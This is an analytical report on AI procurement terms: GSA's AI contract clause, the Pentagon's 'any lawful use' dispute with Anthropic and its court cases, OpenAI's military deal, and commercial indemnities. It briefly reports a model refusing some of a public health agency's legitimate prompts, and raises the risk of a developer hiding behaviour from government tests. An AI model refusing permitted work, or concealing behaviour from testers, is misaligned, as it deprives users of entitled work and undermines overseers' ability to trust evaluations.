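GSA also narrowed the political requirement but couldn't drop it while the executive order remained in force. The final text calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and to have it acknowledge uncertainty. It no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to the final clause, takes its title from Tillipman's response to this change. She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually.

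Contractors must still supply documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an official could still use the accuracy wording to pressure a vendor, but that the shorter text gave officials less room to do so.

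### Who can answer for someone else's model

Industry's harshest comments were about responsibility for AI that a contractor doesn't control. In March, Tillipman had given the example of a small company that sells a document tool built on Anthropic's AI model Claude. The company would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance, although its only link to Anthropic might be a standard agreement for access to the model. She called this a "David and Goliath problem". She also warned that the company could face False Claims Act suits, like the defence contractors with false security scores, over conduct it had no practical way to check.

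GSA responded in June by defining four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own flow-down clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the duties would apply to firms with no part in the main contract. The contractor also had to get each of the four to attest that it had met the requirements, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

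*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes how this worried companies at both ends of the chain. Palantir, which sells data software that can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model did. It asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that GSA lacked the authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with commercial practice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, said its members couldn't guarantee that a model was neutral, stop its developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer reveal as much about the model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted.

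Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, objected on behalf of developers that release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bruce Andrews, the company's chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." An open-weight developer may never learn that a contractor has used its model or receive government data. It couldn't sign a flow-down clause with a customer it had never met, so the June rules would have excluded its models from government work.

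The final text largely follows that principle. GSA deleted the four roles and defined a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data in connection with the contract. The flow-down applies to such firms if they design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. GSA doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line list of its changes, so readers have to infer which comments persuaded it from the wording, which here closely matches Nvidia's argument.

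GSA also relaxed the rules so that contractors needn't pass the foreign-control requirements down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and training data. Open-weight models don't get this exception if their developers publish only the parameters, so the companies that had asked GSA to protect open-weight models got only part of what they wanted.

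Tying duties to the data makes sense for rules about storing or reusing data, but less so for a duty to report weaker guardrails. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a cloud company, which runs it on its own servers for an agency. Because the developer never sees the agency's data, it may not count as a subcontractor and so may have no duty to tell anyone, even if its tests show that a new version helps with more dangerous requests. The prime contractor must notify the agency of such a change but may not know about it. The earlier role-based approach would have put the developer under contract, if it was willing to sign.

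The March draft made a contractor pay "reasonable decommissioning costs", without a limit, if the agency ended the contract because the model broke the unbiased AI principles. The June draft capped these costs but left the percentage for each contracting officer to fill in, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order. If removing a system cost $1.5 million and the order was worth $4 million, the contractor would pay $1 million and the agency $500,000. A fixed figure is easier for vendors to price, which was a common theme of the comments, but the published accounts don't connect the 25% to any particular comment.

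### What counts as the government's data

Vendors can learn a lot about a customer without reading its prompts. If staff in one regional office of a financial regulator suddenly started using an AI tool's document-comparison feature late at night, the vendor might infer from its usage records that an investigation was under way there, even if the records contained no text from the documents.

The June draft protected records like these only if they contained government information or "government usage context", and it defined neither term. This was the main criticism in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026). The draft listed performance metrics, token counts (a measure of how much text the model has processed) and processing times as examples of technical data that a vendor might keep, but how much such records reveal can depend on the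 setting.

She proposed three questions. Does the record exist because the government used the system under this contract? Does it reveal how the government works, and not only how the system performed? If no single record does, could the records together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities? The final definition of "government usage context" uses almost the same criteria. The law firm Alston & Bird lists a functional test of this kind among the suggestions in the public comments.

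Tillipman welcomed the definition but thought more work was needed. She had also raised the problem that the vendor classifies its own records first, and a good definition doesn't solve that. Under the June draft, the vendor didn't have to note which rule it had applied or what it had left out. An agency could ask for existing documents, but it wouldn't know what to ask for unless it already suspected a problem.

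Tillipman also asked how the clause would treat general lessons learned from government work. A vendor paid to find out why officials abandon a task halfway through may discover a design principle that would improve its product for everyone. The draft banned the use of government data to improve commercial products, but it didn't specify when a lesson becomes general enough to no longer count as government data. She suggested borrowing from conflict-of-interest rules. If the same staff worked on both the government system and the commercial product, an agency could presume misuse, and the vendor could rebut this with dated records of independent work.

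### The duties nearest to safety

In the final text, a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about any "material change that materially increases" bias in the model's output, decreases its "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes its answers less truthful or its performance worse. The first draft used similar wording and did not define guardrails or constraints. Because both the change and its effect must be material, the contractor has to decide whether each is important enough to report.

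The March draft counted the seven days from when the contractor identified a change with one of these effects, so the notice could come well after the change itself. If a developer updated a model on 1 March and testing on 20 March showed that it now helped with dangerous requests, a notice on 27 March would have been on time, though the agency would have been using the updated model for 26 days. A contractor that did no testing might never have identified the change. The HHS sample's duty to report known incidents has the same weakness.

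A duty to offer the new model before withdrawing the old one would give the agency more protection. In March, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide both versions side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause also combines notice of changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). An agency could use the overlap to find a weakened guardrail without relying on the vendor to report it.

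Both drafts required a 72-hour notice for security incidents, such as a breach that exposed government data, and daily updates until the problem was solved. In the final text, the contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Neither this notice nor the seven-day one clearly covers a dangerous fault that the model had from the start, because such a fault isn't a change and may not be a violation if the contractor made reasonable efforts.

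Testing could reveal such a fault, and the government can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and anything else it chooses. In March, GSA reserved the right to keep its test data and methods secret. Tillipman agreed that the government should test what it buys, and that publishing every test would let vendors tune their models to pass. But she wanted defined criteria and a chance for vendors to fix problems, so that they wouldn't lose a contract over a test they knew nothing about. She also noted that most agencies lack the capacity to enforce this kind of term. The clause allows testing but doesn't require it, so an agency without the staff or money to test gains little from the right.

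If a test goes badly, the government can suspend its use of the model at any time. The drafts had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Suspension protects the agency that orders it but doesn't stop the vendor from selling the same model to anyone else.

### Buying power in place of a law

Officials and commentators increasingly treat procurement as a way to get what Congress won't pass and agencies can't order. Tillipman objects to this broader use of contracts to govern AI, arguing that contracts between two parties lack the accountability, public deliberation and permanence of a statute. The clause's history supports her point about permanence. In March, GSA wanted to stop vendors' policies from limiting what its AI would do, but it had dropped the idea by June. GSA could bring the idea back in a later version, though the coming rulemaking will give the public another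 chance to comment.

She accepts part of the case for a strong standard clause. Few agencies have the technical and legal skill to negotiate good AI terms themselves, so most may be better off with a demanding default. But she thinks the government should build that skill, and that heavy requirements hurt smaller vendors most, while the largest can absorb the cost or negotiate exemptions. She would have kept the March draft's limits on data use and its terms on testing rights, disclosure, portability, incident reporting and notice of changes.

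Other buyers may copy the clause whether or not GSA has the balance right. Tillipman expected it to become a template for other agencies because it is the most visible AI clause for government-wide contracts. Zava urges private buyers to borrow the structure of the clause's model-change terms, but warns that they lack GSA's bargaining power. That advice doesn't show that any private buyer has done so.

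### Too early for a compliance record

GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. If the refresh went out that day with the 60-day window GSA had planned for the March version, contractors would have until 5 January 2027 to accept it, so many existing schedule contracts may not contain the clause yet. Contracting officers can add it to other existing contracts at their discretion.

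By early December the clause had been mandatory in new contracts for less than seven weeks, too short a time to judge whether vendors comply. Contractors are supposed to show compliance through their flow-down clauses, attestations from subcontractors and records of how they vetted those subcontractors. The firms write most of these documents themselves, much as defence contractors scored their own security.

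The government's tests are an independent check only on how a model behaves. They can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not that a vendor has kept usage records it should have deleted or used them to plan its next product. Most of the clause concerns vendor conduct of this kind, which an agency would probably learn about only from an insider or a leak.

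## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by about 8 July. A vendor that accepts the term can no longer forbid lawful uses, so in this case a standard clause removes safety limits. GSA dropped a similar demand from its civilian clause, but the Pentagon kept its own and blacklisted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, after the company refused the term.

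Most of the Department of War's January memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend.) He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He left the wording of the "any lawful use" clause to an under secretary. He didn't specify who would decide whether a use was lawful, though in practice the department's own officials decide first.

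### What Anthropic refused to sign

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

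In autumn 2025 the department was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. The company has said neither banned use was part of its Pentagon contracts, so the argument was about what the military might do later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that labelling Anthropic a risk implied it was a danger, while invoking the Act implied it was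 essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

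A supplier that refuses a buyer's terms normally loses the sale, but Anthropic stood to lose much more. Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and it estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other vendors could see this when deciding whether to argue with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to replacing Claude in all its classified work.

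### The case for the bans and the case against them

Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it didn't think the model was reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people. It objected to mass surveillance partly because of gaps in the law. Amodei wrote to the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could turn them into a profile of each person. An "any lawful use" term would allow the agency to do this if no law prohibited it.

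The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier shouldn't add its own rules for the military to those in the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. appeal, made this argument on democratic grounds. He wrote that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

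Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. A commander can't wait for a supplier to decide whether a ship's automated defence counts as autonomous warfare when missiles are approaching faster than the crew can approve each shot. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei confirmed before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use.

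The evidence in court made a veto during an operation look unlikely. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The bans were "a purely contractual limit", so a commander who ignored one would have faced a contract dispute later, if Anthropic found out. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with future versions. The department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it, though tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden.

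A model can also refuse a request because of its training, even if the contract allows it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths, but an "any lawful use" term wouldn't prevent it unless the vendor also changed the model.

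### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced the label, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) analysed the parts that OpenAI disclosed, which allow any lawful use and then refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other sensitive subjects. On 2 March, after a public backlash, Altman posted an amendment. Under the amendment, "consistent with applicable laws" (it names three), the system may not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".

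The opening words may mean only that the law also restricts surveillance, in which case the ban applies regardless of what the law permits. Or they may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case it adds almost nothing. Tillipman thinks the rest of the disclosed wording favours the second reading, because it leaves the government to interpret the law.

The three named laws are the Fourth Amendment (which forbids unreasonable searches), the National Security Act of 1947, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). All three bind the government with or without OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If this wording locks in today's rules, a later change wouldn't widen what the Pentagon may do with the system. That matters most for autonomous weapons, where the limit depends partly on the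 Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite. But the wording might not stop government lawyers from reinterpreting a law whose text hasn't changed.

The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. If an analyst asks the system to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and the results include detailed profiles of 400 Americans, the department could argue that it complied because the analyst didn't set out to monitor them. OpenAI would have trouble showing otherwise, because the disclosed wording doesn't define "domestic surveillance". A drafter could close the gap by defining the term to include foreseeable by-products like these, or by requiring the department to log them and restrict their use.

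The last words also exclude some people. FISA's definition of a US person generally covers citizens and permanent residents. If the contract uses the term the same way, the ban may not protect a foreign student in Ohio.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement. This is probably the firmest of the disclosed promises, because it depends on who is using the system, which is easier to establish than why they are using it, and because it rules out some uses that the law would allow.

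### Three ways to limit a military buyer

The two companies' arrangements include three kinds of limit.

| | Ban the vendor interprets | Ban the government interprets | Technical limit the vendor operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's two bans | OpenAI's references to existing law | OpenAI's "safety stack" |
| Who decides a doubtful case first | Both sides, and they may disagree | The department | The vendor's software and staff |
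| When it can stop a use | Usually afterwards, if the vendor learns of it | Before the use if officials object, otherwise afterwards | Before or during the use |
| Main weakness | The vendor can't see what the military does | The buyer judges its own conduct | It may block a lawful use in an emergency |

Only the technical limit works without the government's cooperation at the moment of use. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud for this contract, and that it controls access and monitoring and can update its classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers for forbidden content. Staff with security clearances are also involved. If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more control during an operation than Anthropic ever had, even though the Pentagon complained that Anthropic wanted a veto.

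OpenAI may not be able to keep that control. Tillipman asks which term would take precedence if the safety stack blocked a use that the "any lawful use" term allowed. The disclosed wording doesn't settle this, but Hegseth's memorandum suggests that the department would want the block removed. Altman told his staff he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". This suggests that OpenAI's control depends on its bargaining power.

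Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the department also asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The request appears in contract papers released through a freedom of information lawsuit. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The papers show what the department asked for, at least at one stage, but not what OpenAI accepted.

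### Who else accepted the term

Other developers are still supplying the Pentagon. On 31 August 2026, the department announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include the term, so Google and xAI have probably accepted some version of it, as OpenAI did.

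A place on the portal doesn't prove this, and the contracts are hard to check. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of papers, many heavily blacked out, from the department's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. By early September, the government had released a contract for use on classified networks from only one of the four, OpenAI. Each company may have negotiated its own exceptions, as OpenAI did for the intelligence agencies, so even a full list of signatories wouldn't show how much each had given up.

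### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each label in a different court. Both cases were about what the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses an "any lawful use" term, not whether it may ask for one.

The San Francisco case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the law targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company doesn't become a potential adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to explain why milder measures wouldn't work, which he had not done. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary,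 but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company. But Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another AI vendor. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

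The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. In the majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

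The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The courts also reached opposite conclusions on whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and they seem to have differed over how far to trust the department. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

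For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against an earlier injunction from Lin, and the appeals court in California had put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

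If the D.C. ruling stands, the "any lawful use" term will be much harder to refuse. A vendor that refused it would risk losing its work for other defence contractors as well as its own Pentagon contract.

### What a vendor can do if the government breaks a limit

Suppose a vendor won a ban on domestic surveillance and later learned that the military had ignored it. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor would usually have to keep working and seek a remedy through a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman notes that this process can take months or years and that the usual remedy is money. Money would be of little use here, because the vendor may have lost nothing. The harm would fall on the people under surveillance, who would have no rights under the contract unless it made them third-party beneficiaries.

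Many military AI deals seem to be *other transactions*, agreements the Pentagon can make outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was one. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, so a vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. A company that signs in a hurry may not have negotiated any, and OpenAI reached its deal in a few days.

The chain of contracts makes enforcement harder still. Claude reached the military's classified networks through software from Palantir, and partners such as Palantir accepted Anthropic's usage policy. If the military broke a ban, Anthropic's most direct claim might therefore be against its partner, which may have had no control over what the military did.

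The vendor could also end the contract, but by then the surveillance would have happened, and the military would lose the model for every harmless purpose too. The government might also refuse to let the vendor leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to the report, they depended on it so much that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

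### Whether contracts can do the work of public law

Tillipman calls this way of setting rules "regulation by contract". She objected to the GSA clause on similar grounds, but here the Pentagon is using deals with individual vendors to settle questions about surveillance and weapons that she thinks belong to Congress and the courts. The parties can also rewrite such a deal without public debate. In OpenAI's case, the pressure for a change came from a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, and the public learned of the new terms from Altman's social media account.

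The same episode supports the reply that contracts are fast. OpenAI announced new surveillance wording within three days of the original deal, and Congress would probably have needed months or years to pass anything similar. But the Pentagon could also act quickly to remove limits. Its staff had worked under Anthropic's bans for about two years when Hegseth, with one sentence in a memorandum, told officials to get rid of such limits, though a memorandum could not have removed a statutory ban.

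The argument that contracts may be the only limits available is harder to answer. If Amodei is right that surveillance law wasn't written for AI, a vendor's ban may be the only rule that covers some uses, and even a weak rule could make officials hesitate or give an insider a rule to cite when objecting. But a contractual ban adds most when it forbids something the law permits, and an "any lawful use" term removes those bans. The remaining restrictions mostly repeat laws that the government must obey anyway. OpenAI's exclusion of the intelligence agencies shows that a vendor can still win an exception, though the Pentagon could ask to renegotiate it.

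Thayer's objection to a private veto also applies here. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another company could use the same contractual power to impose limits that the public would reject. Thayer and Tillipman are both concerned about accountability, but he would leave the decision to officials who answer to the president, while she wants Congress and the courts to make it. A statute on military AI would largely answer both objections, since elected representatives would set the limits and no single official could waive them.

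Until there is one, a vendor's limits can hold only if the buyer has no better alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two bans, he would have had to accept them or use weaker models. But Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

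## AI service contracts between private firms

Few private buyers can dictate terms to an AI developer the way the Pentagon does. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, and a small firm has little chance of changing them. Two leading developers' terms give customers strong protection against copyright lawsuits but very little protection if the model hurts someone.

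### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and its later data addendum. OpenAI replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026, but the main terms seem to have survived. ConductAtlas, a company that sells alerts about changes in contract terms, quotes the same right to leave after a cut in service from the new version. Its machine-written summary also lists a 12-month cap and an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

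| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims, with no cap | Intellectual property claims, with no cap |
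| Incident notice | None in the main terms; a separate addendum covers personal data | Breaches of personal data only |
| Notice of model changes | None in the main terms | Only if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer may then leave |
| Audit right | None in the main terms | A copy of the security audit reports once a year, and a privacy audit at the customer's expense where the law requires it |

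These terms don't require either developer to test a model before updating it or to report a safety incident that doesn't involve personal data. For personal data breaches, OpenAI (2025) promises notice "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. The audit reports cover OpenAI's security, so a hospital couldn't use them to find out how often the model gets a dose wrong.

OpenAI's duty to announce reduced functionality might also not cover a dangerous change. A model with weaker guardrails refuses fewer requests, and many customers would see that as an improvement. The GSA clause, by contrast, requires notice of weaker guardrails.

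A customer might argue that OpenAI's warranty covers its published safety reports, so a false statement in one would breach the contract. The warranty defines documentation to include what OpenAI makes publicly available. But the agreement doesn't mention safety reports, and OpenAI could reply that documentation means technical instructions.

Most of the safety duties in these contracts fall on the customer, who must also follow the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's customers must decide where a person should review the output, and must warn their own users to check its factual claims. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare agrees not to rely primarily or solely on the output when making decisions about a patient.

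The strongest inspection right belongs to a developer, Anthropic. Its *Service Specific Terms* allow it to designate some of its systems as "Covered Models" and then keep and review customers' prompts and outputs for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to retain them. This could help Anthropic catch dangerous misuse, but it doesn't give customers a way to check Anthropic's own testing.

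### What the cap would pay

Suppose the integrator in the hospital example buys directly from the developer for $60,000 a year, and a faulty discharge letter leaves it owing the hospital $2 million. Under either company's cap, the integrator could normally recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. It would first have to show that the developer had broken a promise or been negligent. It might recover nothing, because both companies exclude most indirect losses.

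If the letter had instead copied a medical publisher's text and the publisher had won $2 million in court, the developer would have paid the full amount, unless an exception to the indemnity applied.

A cap based on fees has little to do with how much harm a product can cause. A firm that drafts thousands of advertisements a day may pay far more than one that drafts a few discharge letters, and so would have a higher cap.

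The patient never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit what she could claim from the developer. But under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the integrator had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the integrator's own application, and the cap didn't apply to that duty. If the patient sued OpenAI over the letter, OpenAI could try to make the integrator cover the full cost. Anthropic's indemnity clause is narrower and covers claims related to the customer's data or to uses that break Anthropic's rules.

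Customers have even less protection when they use experimental features. Anthropic offers no indemnity for them and limits its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI excluded all liability for beta services and warned that they hadn't gone through the same security auditing as its other products.

Limits like these are common in online services generally. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts such an exclusion on 292 of the 352 platforms the company tracks, many of which aren't AI companies. This is a monitoring vendor's own count, but it suggests AI developers mostly carried over the software industry's usual terms.

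### Four months of copyright promises

In 2023, businesses worried that a chatbot might reproduce copyrighted work and expose them to a lawsuit. That September, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistants or their output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment* (2023) reports that the company was responding to customers' concerns, and that the promise covered only customers who used its built-in guardrails.

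Google followed on 12 October, when *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) announced one indemnity for claims about the data Google used to train its models and another for claims about their output. The output indemnity didn't cover customers who deliberately infringed someone's rights, and it required customers to use tools such as source citations. Google put both indemnities in its public service terms, so existing customers got them without amending their contracts.

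In its *Business terms* of 14 November 2023, OpenAI offered to cover claims that its services, including the training data, infringed intellectual property. A similar promise from Anthropic took effect on 1 January 2024 for customers using its models directly, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM had also made such promises by then.

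Four of the largest AI vendors adopted much the same term in about four months, whereas finance officials had spent nearly a decade asking for collective action clauses. Each vendor could change its own standard terms, and customers had no reason to object to extra protection.

Some AI vendors don't indemnify customers against intellectual property claims over AI output. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, expressly excludes claims about infringing output from its indemnity. Secondhand figures on stateofai.pages.dev, attributed to the contract-data vendor TermScout, suggest that only 33% of AI vendors offered any intellectual property indemnity in March 2025, while 88% capped their own liability. These figures are only a rough guide, but they fit a pattern in which large companies offer the indemnity and many smaller ones don't.

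### The conditions attached to the cover

The exceptions to an indemnity determine who pays when a customer has been careless. OpenAI's current indemnity for output doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant filter or safety feature, or knew that the output was likely to infringe. The customer can also lose the indemnity by changing the output or combining it with another company's product. Integrators routinely combine products this way, so they may have less protection than a firm that only uses ChatGPT.

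From December 2023, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* set conditions for customers who built their own products on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. These customers had to instruct the model not to infringe copyright and test their products for copied material. If testing found significant copying, they had to address it and keep a report. For open-ended writing tools, they also had to run a filter against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

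Microsoft offered customers financial cover against lawsuits to get them to test their products and run a safety filter, without any law requiring it. We don't know how many did. Microsoft asks for the test report only when a customer makes a claim, so a firm that never gets sued may never have to show that it ran the tests. The Pentagon similarly relied on contractors' own security scores, but a contractor that reported a false score risked a fraud case, while a Microsoft customer risks only losing its cover.

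The conditions can also change, and a customer that read the contract only when it signed could easily miss a new one. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four edits made in the year to November 2026 to the terms on responsible use of its AI services. Microsoft gives customers six months to meet most new conditions. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that the company removed a paragraph about the copyright commitment from one product's terms without listing the change. The commitment still applied, but not to most outside models that customers connect to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants.

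### Why safety promises didn't follow

One explanation is that copyright claims were a known, insurable obstacle to sales. The evidence is strongest that they hindered sales. Microsoft said it was responding to customers' concerns, and Google said that many customers had asked for clarification about training data. Both companies were promoting their products, but they had little reason to accept the risk of copyright claims unless it helped them sell.

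The risk was only partly "known". Software vendors had long indemnified customers against intellectual property claims. Google described its training-data promise as "not a new protection", and Microsoft extended an existing indemnity. Their lawyers could adapt a familiar clause, which probably made the AI indemnities easier to adopt. But the size of the risk was uncertain, because in late 2023 courts had barely begun to decide whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission.

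The claim that insurance mattered has less support. Microsoft and Google promised to pay the costs themselves, and large companies can absorb losses that would ruin a small one. They then limited their exposure with filters and exclusions, much as an insurer might.

Indemnifying customers against copyright claims also suited vendors because they faced lawsuits over training data anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI keep control of the defence when they indemnify a customer, so one legal argument can protect the vendor and thousands of customers. Claims over physical harm would vary more, since one might involve a wrong dose and another a machine that moved at the wrong moment. A single serious accident could also cost far more than the customer ever paid in fees.

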